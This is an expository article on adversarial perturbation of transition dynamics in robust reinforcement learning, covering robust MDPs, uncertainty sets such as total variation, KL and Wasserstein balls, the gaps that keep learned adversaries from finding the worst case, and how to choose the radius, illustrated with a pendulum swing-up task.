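# Adversarial perturbations of transition dynamics in reinforcement learning, and how limits on the adversary affect the worst case it finds

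## What a transition adversary is and why one is used

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring high reward. Agents for physical tasks usually learn in a simulator, and no simulator reproduces the real machine exactly. A transition adversary is a second decision-maker that changes how the simulated world responds to the agent's actions, within set limits, to make the agent's reward as low as possible. Researchers use such adversaries to train agents that tolerate a mismatch between simulator and reality, and to estimate how badly a trained agent could perform. The estimate can miss the true worst case if the adversary searches poorly or if its form rules out the most harmful change.

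### The decision problem

A pendulum on a motor serves as the example. The controller reads the angle $\theta$ from upright and the angular velocity $\dot\theta$, applies a torque $T$, and has to swing the pendulum up and hold it there. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, one of the founding papers of the field, used the equation of motion

$$ml^2\ddot\theta = -\mu\dot\theta + mgl\sin\theta + T,$$

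with mass $m$ = 1 kg, rod length $l$ = 1 m, friction coefficient $\mu$ = 0.01 and gravity $g$ = 9.8 m/s². Suppose that the engineer who builds the simulator knows the mass and the rod length only roughly.

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (here the pairs of angle and velocity), a set of actions (the torques), a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for each step, and a transition kernel $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the swing-up task the reward was $\cos\theta - 1 - 0.04T^2$, which is highest when the pendulum is upright and the motor applies no torque.

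The simulator's kernel, with both mass and length at 1, is the nominal kernel. Every other mass or length gives a different one. Dividing the equation of motion by $ml^2$ shows how they differ:

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - \frac{\mu}{ml^2}\dot\theta + \frac{T}{ml^2}.$$

Tripling the mass doesn't change the gravity term but reduces the motor's effect by two thirds. Lengthening the rod to 1.2 m reduces the gravity term by a sixth and the motor's effect by about 31%.

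A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return of a policy under a kernel is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

The value function $v^{\pi,P}(s)$ is the same quantity for an episode that starts in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, a recursion in which the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the state that follows. An error in the kernel enters this recursion at every step, so small errors can accumulate. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) wrote in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices* that they studied the problem because optimal policies can be very sensitive to transition probabilities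 that people can often estimate only poorly.

### The worst case as a game

The robust approach replaces the single kernel by an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which holds every kernel that the adversary may use. For the pendulum it might contain the kernels for all masses from 1 to 3 kg and all rods from 0.8 to 1.2 m. The robust problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

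The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy $\pi$, and a kernel that attains it is a worst-case kernel for that policy. Maximising the robust value differs from domain randomisation, a common robotics technique in which the trainer draws masses and lengths at random and the agent maximises its average return over the draws. A policy with an excellent average return can still fail at a particular mass, such as 3 kg. Maximising the robust value also differs from classical robust control, which *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) notes is concerned with stability independently of any reward function.

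The formula can naturally be read as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) describes an agent that picks a policy and an adversary that sees the policy and then picks the transition probabilities that minimise the agent's reward. The order matters because the adversary tailors its choice to the policy. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) also notes that, in the basic version, the agent may adapt its actions to what it has seen so far, while the adversary commits to one set of transition probabilities before the episode begins.

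The adversary's problem can be hard to solve. Grand-Clément shows that, for a general convex uncertainty set, even deciding whether a fixed policy's robust value falls below a given number is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none. The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether a network has a closed route that visits every node exactly once. The adversary's problem is much easier if the set is rectangular, meaning that its choice of probabilities in one state doesn't restrict its choices in another. The adversary then faces an ordinary MDP with the same states, where its action in each state is a choice of next-state probabilities and its reward is the agent's with the sign reversed. A reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the adversary as well as the agent.

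Rectangularity also makes the robust Bellman equation work. If $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of next-state distributions open to the adversary after action $a$ in state $s$, the equation reads

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

The agent scores each action by its expected value under the worst transition probabilities the adversary is allowed to choose, then takes the action with the highest score. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, while a second action is worth 8.5 for certain (ignoring discounting and rewards along the way). Under the nominal kernel, the first action is better, with an expected value of 9. If the adversary can shift 0.1 of the probability from the good state to the bad one, the first action's value falls to 8 and the agent should choose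 the second.

Applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to a unique solution, because each pass multiplies any error by at most $\gamma$. Grand-Clément separates this result from the claim that the solution is the best attainable robust value. Convergence holds for any compact uncertainty set when the equation takes its general form with randomised actions, but the claim about the robust value needs rectangularity. The equation above applies when the adversary can choose separately for each state-action pair. If it can choose separately only for each state, the set must also be convex, and the agent may have to randomise its actions.

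The pendulum with one unknown mass doesn't meet this requirement, because its mass is the same in every state. Applying the recursion anyway lets the adversary make the bob heavy in one position and light in the next. The resulting value can't be higher than the true robust value, so any error is pessimistic.

### Transitions, actions, observations and rewards

An adversary need not act on the transition kernel directly. In their survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022) sort the literature by what the adversary controls: the transition probabilities themselves, external forces on the system, the agent's actions, or its observations. They call the adversary's domain the dictating factor because a policy becomes robust only to the variations included in the inner minimisation.

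Under an observation adversary, the pendulum still moves as the nominal kernel prescribes, but the controller receives a false angle and uses it to choose the torque. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, treat this as a separate problem of acting on partial information, with a goal other than robustness to the worst transition function. Perturbed rewards are easier to handle than perturbed transitions. For a fixed policy and kernel, the agent visits each state and action with fixed frequencies, and the return is the sum of the rewards weighted by those frequencies. Changing the kernel changes the frequencies, and the return then depends on products of many transition probabilities.

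Action perturbations come closest to transition perturbations. Suppose the agent intends action $a$, and the adversary replaces it with an action $a'$ drawn from a rule $\nu(a'\mid s,a)$. To the agent this looks exactly like a new kernel,

$$P_\nu(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a'}\nu(a'\mid s,a)\,P_0(s'\mid s,a'),$$

where $P_0$ is the nominal one. The equivalence is complete if the rule depends only on the current state and intended action, and if the reward does not depend on which action the motor actually carried out. (A torque penalty like the one in the pendulum task breaks the second condition unless it applies to the intended torque.) In the other direction the equivalence often fails. Tampering with actions can produce only mixtures of next-state distributions that some action in that state already produces.

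In the pendulum this restriction costs little, because the motor acts on the only joint. Take a real pendulum of 3 kg with friction 0.3, and a simulator that still assumes 1 kg and 0.01. Subtracting one equation of motion from the other shows that the simulator reproduces the real motion exactly if somebody adds the torque

$$w=-\tfrac{2}{3}T-0.09\,\dot\theta .$$

A wrong mass and a wrong friction coefficient are therefore equivalent to a single disturbance of the action, provided that the adversary's limit allows a torque of that size. The formula also shows that random noise is a poor substitute, because the disturbance follows the controller's torque and opposes it at every moment. Morimoto and Doya warned that modelling errors can produce strongly correlated disturbances, for which the usual Gaussian assumption fails. The equivalence does not hold for a walking robot, because changes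 to its joint torques cannot in general reproduce the effect of an icy floor.

### Modelling error, hard practice and real attackers

In most of this literature, the adversary represents the engineer's uncertainty about the true transition kernel, not a real opponent. The limits on the adversary define the set of kernels it can choose from, and they should reflect how large that uncertainty is. If the set is built from data and contains the true kernel with 95% probability, then with at least 95% probability the optimal robust policy earns at least its robust value (its worst-case return over the set) in the real system. This follows from a result that Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. The guarantee requires the exact minimum over the set, so it does not cover the higher value found by a learned adversary that fails to reach that minimum.

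An adversary can also be useful purely as a training aid. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) compared theirs to hard-example mining, the practice of training a learner on the cases it gets wrong. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. On four simulated locomotion tasks, policies trained against an adversary earned a higher mean reward than policies trained by the same algorithm without one, even in tests with no disturbance. The adversary does not have to find the worst case to provide this benefit, and one that is only somewhat effective may be enough. Pinto and colleagues observe that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from doing the task. At zero strength, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

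A transition adversary can also represent a real attacker. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on observations and on dynamics, and discusses people who manipulate the environment or the agent's perception to induce faulty decisions. Here the adversary's limits should reflect what an attacker can reach and alter, which may have little to do with how accurately the pendulum's mass was measured. One successful simulated attack within those limits demonstrates a weakness, but a failed search does not rule one out, because the search may simply have been poor.

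### From robust dynamic programming to learned adversaries

The idea is older than deep learning. Iyengar traces work on MDPs with ambiguous transition probabilities to Satia and Lave in 1973, who confined the transition matrix to a polytope, a region with flat faces. They did not say how to construct the polytope, and Iyengar reports that the robust problem took at least an order of magnitude more computation to solve than the ordinary one.

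Two 2005 papers made the approach practical for problems with discrete states. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that their robust problem has no duality gap, meaning that its value does not depend on which player commits first. They solved it with a variant of dynamic programming, which works backwards through the Bellman equation. Iyengar (2005) made rectangularity the central assumption of the theory. In the earlier report version, he had argued that Nilim and El Ghaoui wrote down a robust Bellman equation without showing that its solution is the robust value, and that no one could show this without assuming rectangularity in some form. He credited them, however, with the first efficient solutions for sets built from statistical confidence regions. With such sets, the robust calculation takes only modestly more computation than the ordinary one, typically by a factor logarithmic in the number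 of states.

A second line of work came from control engineering. Morimoto and Doya, in a conference paper of 2000 and a journal article of 2005, connected reinforcement learning to $H_\infty$ control, a theory of controllers that hold up under the worst disturbance. It measures a controller by the largest ratio of output error to disturbance that any disturbance can achieve:

$$\sup_{w}\frac{\lVert z\rVert_2}{\lVert w\rVert_2}\le\kappa ,$$

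where $z$ is the error signal, $w$ the disturbance, and $\kappa$ the bound that the designer wants. A result called the small gain theorem links this bound to modelling error. If the missing part of the model acts as a stable feedback from error to disturbance with gain below $1/\kappa$, the system remains stable. Meeting the bound is equivalent to a game in which the disturber tries to raise $\lVert z\rVert^2-\kappa^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ and the controller tries to lower it. The disturber pays for every unit of disturbance, so a price takes the place of a hard limit.

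Morimoto and Doya applied this to reinforcement learning by adding $\kappa^2w^2$ to the agent's reward and training a "disturber" alongside the controller. Near the upright position, where the pendulum is almost linear, the learned controller and disturber nearly matched the solution from $H_\infty$ theory. This is an unusually strong check on a learned adversary because the exact answer was available for comparison. For the full swing-up, they trained at 1 kg with friction 0.01 and tested at 3 kg with friction 0.3, without varying the rod length. The robust controller swung the heavier pendulum up and the standard one could not. On the original pendulum, the robust controller performed slightly worse, needing more swings than the standard one.

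Pinto and colleagues brought the disturber to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Citing $H_\infty$ methods, they treated modelling errors as extra forces and trained a neural network to apply them, for instance as a two-dimensional push on the foot of a simulated one-legged hopper. They argued that it was infeasible to list every parameter in which the simulator might differ from reality, and that a learned opponent would seek out harmful disturbances without such a list. This method does not guarantee an exact minimum, which the robust Bellman equation had offered only for small sets of states and tractable uncertainty sets. The $H_\infty$ idea remains in use. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adopts an objective based on the ratio of cost to disturbance, on the grounds that an adversary without explicit regularisation can raise the cost arbitrarily by enlarging its disturbances, which destabilises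 learning.

### Two ways to miss the worst case

A learned adversary can fall short for two separate reasons. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the adversary class, meaning all the adversaries that a chosen parameterisation (a neural network of a certain size, say) can express, and let $P_\nu$ be the kernel that results from adversary $\nu$. The restriction gap is the loss from searching only within the class:

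$$\Delta_{\text{restr}}(\pi)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}}R(\pi,P_\nu)-\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P).$$

The optimisation gap is the loss from imperfect training within it, where $\hat\nu$ is the adversary that training actually found:

$$\Delta_{\text{opt}}(\pi)=R(\pi,P_{\hat\nu})-\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}}R(\pi,P_\nu).$$

The restriction gap and the optimisation gap add up to the distance between the measured worst case and the true robust value. For example, suppose a policy has a nominal return of 100 and a robust value of 40. If the best adversary in the class can reduce the return to 55, but training finds one that reduces it only to 80, the restriction gap is 15 and the optimisation gap is 25. The experimenter measures a loss of one fifth of the return under attack, although the policy can lose three fifths. Longer training could close at most the optimisation gap, and only a richer class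 of adversaries could close the restriction gap.

The optimisation gap can never be negative. The restriction gap can't be negative either if every adversary in the class stays inside the uncertainty set, and in that case a weak adversary always makes a policy look more robust than it is. If the real pendulum has a fixed but unknown mass, however, an adversary that changes the mass mid-swing is outside the set. The return under that adversary may be below the robust value, so the test may make the policy look less robust than it is.

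Overestimating the worst-case return within the set also distorts comparisons between policies, because both gaps depend on the policy. Suppose a second policy has a robust value of 60 and the trained adversary brings its return down to 70. This policy is the safer of the two, yet it scores below the first policy's 80. Training an agent to maximise its return against a particular adversary makes the distortion worse, because the agent will drift towards policies which that adversary attacks badly. Pinto and colleagues kept retraining their adversary because an agent could otherwise overfit to a fixed opponent.

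The same inequality applies to the best attainable value. Zouitine and colleagues build a finite list of bad kernels one at a time, solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for each. They prove that the value they compute from the list never rises as the list grows and never drops below the robust value for the full set. The sequence of values therefore converges, but it may settle above the robust value if the search for the next bad kernel fails. This makes a worst-case estimate that has stopped falling weak evidence that the search has found the true worst case.

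## Setting how far each transition may be moved

A robust value is always relative to an uncertainty set, so the engineer has to fix the set before anyone can say how far a learned adversary falls short of the worst case. With an sa-rectangular set, this comes down to one state-action pair at a time. Let $p$ be the nominal distribution over next states after some action, $q$ the adversary's replacement, and $v$ the values of the next states. The adversary solves

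$$\min_{q}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,v(s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(q,p)\le\rho,$$

where $D$ measures how much two distributions differ and $\rho$ is the radius.

Suppose an action can lead to three states worth 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected value is 7.8. The values stay fixed in this example, but in a full calculation they would be robust values, which already include the harm the adversary does at later steps.

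### Total variation and contamination

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability,

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(q,p)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|q(s')-p(s')|,$$

which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn $p$ into $q$. Conventions vary. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) includes the factor of one half, while Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, leave it out, so their radius of 0.2 is a radius of 0.1 here.

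Each unit of probability that the adversary moves lowers the agent's expected value by the difference in value between the state it leaves and the state it enters. The adversary therefore does the most harm by moving probability from the best state to the worst. With a radius of 0.1, the probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the expected value falls to 6.8. If the best state has less probability than the radius allows the adversary to move, the adversary moves all of it and then takes from the next best state.

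A contamination set contains the mixtures

$$q=(1-R)\,p+R\,q',$$

where $q'$ can be any distribution at all. The environment follows the nominal kernel with probability $1-R$ and otherwise does whatever the adversary likes. The worst choice of $q'$ puts everything on the lowest-valued state, so the worst-case value is $(1-R)$ times the nominal mean plus $R$ times the lowest value. For $R=0.1$ this is $0.9\times7.8=7.02$, with probabilities 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19. The adversary does less damage than under total variation because it must take the same proportion from every state, including the bad ones.

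Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, note that the contamination set lies inside the total variation ball of the same radius. A minimum over a larger set can't be higher, so the total variation set is at least as conservative. Here its minimum is 6.8, against 7.02 for the contamination set. Wang and Zou instead conclude that the total variation set is less conservative.

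Contamination also has a mild effect on the policy. If $R$ is the same everywhere and rewards depend only on the current state and action, the term with the lowest value is the same constant for every state and action, so it can't change which action is best. The optimal robust policy is therefore the optimal policy for the nominal problem with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$ in place of $\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.1$, the discount factor drops to 0.891, which shortens the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ from 100 steps to about 9.

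*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) calls contamination equivalent to an earlier method in which an adversary perturbs the agent's actions. Both methods use a mixture, but the contamination adversary can send the agent to a state that no action leads to, which an adversary that controls only the actions can't do.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence and exponential tilting

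The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two distributions, with the adversary's distribution doing the averaging:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{s'}q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}.$$

To find the minimum, attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the limit and set the derivative with respect to each $q(s')$ to zero. This gives $v(s')+\lambda\log\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}=\text{constant}$, and hence

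$$q(s')=\frac{p(s')\,e^{-\eta v(s')}}{\sum_{x}p(x)\,e^{-\eta v(x)}},\qquad \eta=\frac1\lambda .$$

This operation is called exponential tilting. The inverse temperature $\eta$ grows with the radius. At $\eta=0.1$, tilting multiplies the three nominal probabilities by $e^{-1}$, $e^{-0.6}$ and 1, giving 0.221, 0.165 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.455, 0.339 and 0.206. The expected value is then 6.58, and the KL divergence from the nominal distribution is about 0.0645. The multiplier $\lambda$ is also the dual variable that some training methods use in place of an explicit adversary.

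The two radii are on different scales, so the lower value doesn't mean that KL sets are inherently harsher. The total variation worst case of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a KL divergence of 0.047 from the nominal distribution, which puts it inside the KL ball of radius 0.0645. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so this KL ball fits inside a total variation ball of radius 0.18.

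The sets also differ in which actions they make look fragile. Gotoh and colleagues work out the loss for small radii in single-period problems. In terms of rewards, the total variation loss is the radius times the gap between the best and worst values, and the contamination loss is the radius times the gap between the mean and the worst value. For KL and other smooth divergences the loss follows the standard deviation. The KL formula is

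$$\text{loss}\approx\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_p(v)} .$$

In the example the variance is 9.96, so the formula gives a loss of 1.13, close to the exact 1.22. The loss scales with the square root of the radius, so a radius 100 times smaller still causes about a tenth of the loss, and a KL radius that looks negligible can matter.

A policy that is robust in one of these senses may be fragile in another. Gotoh and colleagues point out that a solution designed to lower one measure of sensitivity can be less robust than the ordinary solution by other measures.

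### States that the nominal kernel never reaches

Suppose there is also a fourth state, worth −20, that the nominal kernel never reaches from this state-action pair. The total variation adversary sends its 0.1 of probability there instead of to the state worth 0, and the value falls from 6.8 to 4.8. The value under contamination falls from 7.02 to 5.02. The KL value remains 6.58, because tilting multiplies each nominal probability by a factor, so the fourth state's probability stays at zero.

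Increasing the KL radius doesn't let the adversary reach the state worth −20. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive nominal probability, the adversary puts all its probability on the worst state that the nominal kernel can reach. In the example, the value falls to 0 when the radius reaches $\log 10\approx2.3$, and it stays at 0 for any larger radius.

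An engineer can impose the same restriction on other sets. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives a greedy algorithm for $L_\infty$ sets, which cap the change in each single probability. The algorithm sorts only the nominal successors of a state, then shifts probability between them. With this restriction, the total variation value in the example would stay at 6.8. Whether to allow new successors is a separate modelling decision, and it can matter more than the radius.

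Whether the set allows new next states also matters for learned adversaries. Suppose the engineer chooses the unrestricted total variation set, but the adversary can only reweight next states drawn from the simulator. The lowest value it can find is 6.8, while the true minimum is 4.8, so a single step produces a restriction gap of 2. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) approximates the worst-case kernel by this kind of resampling, which suits a KL set because no kernel in that set gives probability to a state the simulator cannot produce.

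Deterministic simulators are an extreme case. In the pendulum simulator, each state and torque lead to exactly one next state. A KL ball of any finite radius around such a kernel contains only the kernel itself, so the adversary cannot change anything. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the adversary can move a balanced pendulum to the hanging position in a single time step with probability 0.1. Neither set includes the kernel of a pendulum with a slightly different mass. Whenever the motor applies a torque, a 1.01 kg pendulum moves to a very slightly different next state than a 1 kg pendulum does. For those state-action pairs, the total variation distance between the two kernels is therefore 1, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite.

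### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the states are. Let $\xi(x,y)$ be the probability that the adversary carries from state $x$ to state $y$, and $c(x,y)$ the cost of carrying one unit that far, usually a distance. Then

$$W(q,p)=\min_{\xi}\ \sum_{x,y}\xi(x,y)\,c(x,y),$$

where the minimum runs over all transport plans that turn $p$ into $q$. The radius is a transport budget, in units of probability times distance.

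Suppose the states in the running example, worth 10, 6 and 0, are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Moving probability from 10 to 6 lowers the agent's value by 4 per unit of distance, from 10 to 0 by 5, and from 6 to 0 by 6. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary therefore moves 0.1 of probability from the middle state to the worst, which lowers the value to 7.2.

The effect of the state worth −20 now depends on its position. At position 3, it is a short move from the state worth 0, and the adversary uses that move to lower the value to 5.8. At position 12, even the best move to it lowers the value by only 2.5 per unit of distance, so the adversary doesn't use it and the value stays at 7.2.

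| Set | Radius | Worst-case probabilities of the states worth 10, 6 and 0 | Value | Value with the extra state worth −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal kernel only | 0 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Contamination | 0.1 | 0.54, 0.27, 0.19 | 7.02 | 5.02 |
| KL | 0.0645 | 0.455, 0.339, 0.206 | 6.58 | 6.58 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 (near) or 7.2 (far) |

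A Wasserstein set suits the pendulum much better. The distance between two deterministic kernels at a given state and torque is the distance between their next states, so a small error in mass needs only a small radius. But someone has to choose the metric, including, for instance, how many radians per second of velocity error count as much as one radian of angle error. A poor metric can assign a large distance to a harmful state that a real modelling error would easily reach.

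*Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) describes Wasserstein sets as covering errors in the outcomes themselves, and divergence sets as covering errors in their probabilities. In its model, the next state is a known function of the state, the action and a random noise term. The adversary can change only the distribution of the noise, so the limit applies to that distribution instead of the distribution of the next state. In one example, a workshop, the next job's waiting time depends on the current waiting time, the service rate and the random gap between orders. The adversary can change the distribution of the gaps, but not the formula for the waiting time.

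A Wasserstein set can also have no useful effect. Gotoh and colleagues give an inventory problem in which the steepest slope of the cost is the same for every sensible order quantity, so the robust order is the same as the ordinary one over a large range of radii. They suggest that a Wasserstein set may be a poor choice for this problem.

### What form the worst kernel takes

In all these sets the adversary needs to know surprisingly little about the state it is attacking. Kumar and colleagues make this exact for norm balls. They write the adversary's distribution as $q=p+c$, where the entries of $c$ sum to zero and its $\ell_p$ norm is at most $\beta$. They also drop the requirement that every entry of $q$ be non-negative. The nominal distribution then vanishes from the adversary's problem, which is to minimise $\sum_{s'}c(s')v(s')$. The best $c$ depends only on the values and on $\beta$,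 and the values are the same whichever state and action the agent comes from. The worst-case kernel is therefore

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=P_0(s'\mid s,a)-\beta(s,a)\,u(s'),$$

with one vector $u$ for the whole problem. Write the change as a table with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state. Every row is a multiple of the same row, which makes it a matrix of rank one.

For the $\ell_1$ norm, the vector $u$ is ½ at the best state, −½ at the worst and 0 elsewhere. With $\beta=0.2$, this gives the same probabilities as the total variation solution, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For the $\ell_2$ norm, $u$ is the value function minus its unweighted average, rescaled to length one. States with above-average values therefore lose probability and those with below-average values gain it, in proportion to their distance from the average. With $\beta=0.1$, the example gives probabilities of 0.534,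 0.291 and 0.175, and a value of 7.09.

The formula also saves a lot of computing time. On random problems with 500 states and 50 actions, a policy update took 1.3 times as long as an ordinary update when it used the formula, and 925 times as long when it found the worst case by linear programming.

An exact adversary for such a set needs only one score for each next state and one perturbation size for each state-action pair, not a separate rule for each state and action. The set already fixes the sizes, though some trained adversaries vary their strength from state to state. The scores are harder to get because they come from the robust value function of the current policy. They change as the agent learns, so a fixed adversary becomes outdated.

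Dropping the non-negativity requirement can make the computed worst case too pessimistic. Take a second state-action pair with nominal probabilities 0, 0.9 and 0.1 for the same three states. Its nominal value is 5.4. With $\beta=0.2$, the rank-one formula gives "probabilities" of −0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and a value of 4.4. The true total variation worst case is 0, 0.8 and 0.2, with a value of 4.8. An adversary that searches too narrowly errs in the opposite direction. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their set may include "absurd models" and lead to needlessly conservative policies. Once real probabilities are required, the changes for the two pairs are no longer multiples of each other, and the rank-one structure is lost.

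Kumar and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to KL and related divergences. In the KL worst case, the tilting formula gives the log-ratio of the new probability to the old one as $-v(s')/\lambda(s,a)$ plus a constant for each state-action pair. So the adversary again needs only the value of the next state and one temperature for each pair.

### Choosing the radius

An engineer who has data from the real system can set the radius from the sampling error. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) builds an exact binomial confidence interval for each transition probability. Suppose 100 observed transitions led to the three states 60, 30 and 10 times. The 95% intervals are then about 0.50–0.70, 0.21–0.40 and 0.05–0.18, and the worst distribution within them has a value of about 6.9. With 1,000 observations in the same proportions, the worst-case value would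 be about 7.55. Each interval must be somewhat wider for all three to hold at once with 95% confidence. For a state-action pair with no data, the set is the whole probability simplex, and the adversary may choose any next state.

Unlike a KL limit, intervals of this kind let the adversary give probability to an outcome that never occurred in the data. If the engineer lists the state worth −20 as a possible outcome and it never occurred in 100 trials, its probability interval still extends to about 0.036, and the worst-case value drops to about 6.0.

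Grand-Clément's guarantee for sets built from data makes a confidence level a natural way to choose the set's size. Gotoh and colleagues object that a level such as 95% is chosen without regard to the objective, and that there is no reason to expect it to give good performance on new data. More fundamentally, this method covers only sampling error. A million transitions from a simulator give a very precise estimate of the simulator's kernel but no information about how far the real machine differs from it. The guarantees in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) cover both finite samples and the limit of unlimited data, but they too concern a set around a distribution estimated from samples.

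The engineer has to rely on physical tolerances for that difference. Suppose the pendulum's mass is between 1 and 3 kg, and the motor applies a torque of 3 N·m for one time step of 0.02 s. The motor adds 3 rad/s² to the acceleration of the lightest pendulum and 1 rad/s² to that of the heaviest. After one step their velocities differ by about 0.04 rad/s, which is a suitable Wasserstein radius for that torque. The required radius is almost zero when there is no torque, so a single radius for all actions would be far too large in some cases. Even a well-fitted radius allows errors that no wrong mass could cause, such as extra acceleration in the direction of the torque.

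When there are neither data nor tolerances, people tune the radius. The radius matters only when it changes a decision. Suppose the agent in the three-state example could instead take an action worth 7 for certain. The robust choice switches to this safe action at a total variation radius of 0.08, a contamination level of about 0.10 or a KL radius of about 0.029. If the state worth −20 is possible, the switch happens below 0.03 for both total variation and contamination. Gotoh and colleagues recommend computing solutions for a range of radii, plotting expected performance against sensitivity, and choosing a point where a small loss in performance brings a large gain in robustness. Cross-validation, which picks the radius with the best average result on held-out data, is less suitable because it doesn't measure the protection that the radius is meant to provide.

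If the radius is too large, the agent can't learn to distinguish actions by where they lead. At a total variation radius of 1, the adversary can make every action lead to the worst state in the whole problem, so the agent can only compare immediate rewards. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, a 2021 paper on Wasserstein sets, warns that optimising against arbitrary dynamics produces a system that doesn't perform at all. A radius that seems small for one step can have this effect over an episode, because the adversary can use it at every step. With a contamination level of 0.1, the chance that 50 consecutive steps all follow the nominal kernel is about 0.5%.

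### How much data a robust policy needs

Sample complexity is the number of draws from the nominal kernel that an algorithm needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value lies within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The standard analysis assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that returns a next state for any state-action pair on request. Ordinary reinforcement learning then needs about

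$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$$

draws, up to constants and logarithms, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

Robustness can make learning cheaper. For total variation sets, Wang, Bastian and colleagues quote an optimal rate of

$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\min\Big\{\frac1\rho,\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big\}.$$

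With $\gamma=0.99$ and a radius of $\rho=0.1$, this is a tenth of the ordinary requirement. The requirement falls because the adversary can send the agent from any state to the worst one with probability $\rho$. No state's value can then exceed the worst state's by more than about $1/\rho$, and values that differ less are easier to estimate. The reduction comes from the same unrealistic jumps that make total variation a poor model of how a pendulum's dynamics might change.

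KL sets are harder to learn with because tilting magnifies rare transitions, so an error in a small probability becomes a large error in the worst case. The best earlier upper bound on the number of samples needed was proportional to $1/\big(p_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2\big)$ at every radius. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $p_{\min}=0.1$, that is 1,000 times the ordinary requirement, even when the radius is so small that the problem is almost the ordinary one. Wang, Bastian and colleagues proved that for radii below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$, learning a robust policy takes no more data than learning an ordinary one, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

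For $\gamma=0.99$ that covers only radii below 0.0001. At the example's radius of 0.0645, with $p_{\min}=0.1$, their upper bound is roughly 25 times the ordinary requirement and their lower bound roughly 6 times, so some extra samples are unavoidable. Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the requirement becomes about $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/p_{\min}$. It no longer depends on the accuracy $\epsilon$, because the agent only needs to have seen every possible next state, not to know how likely each one is.

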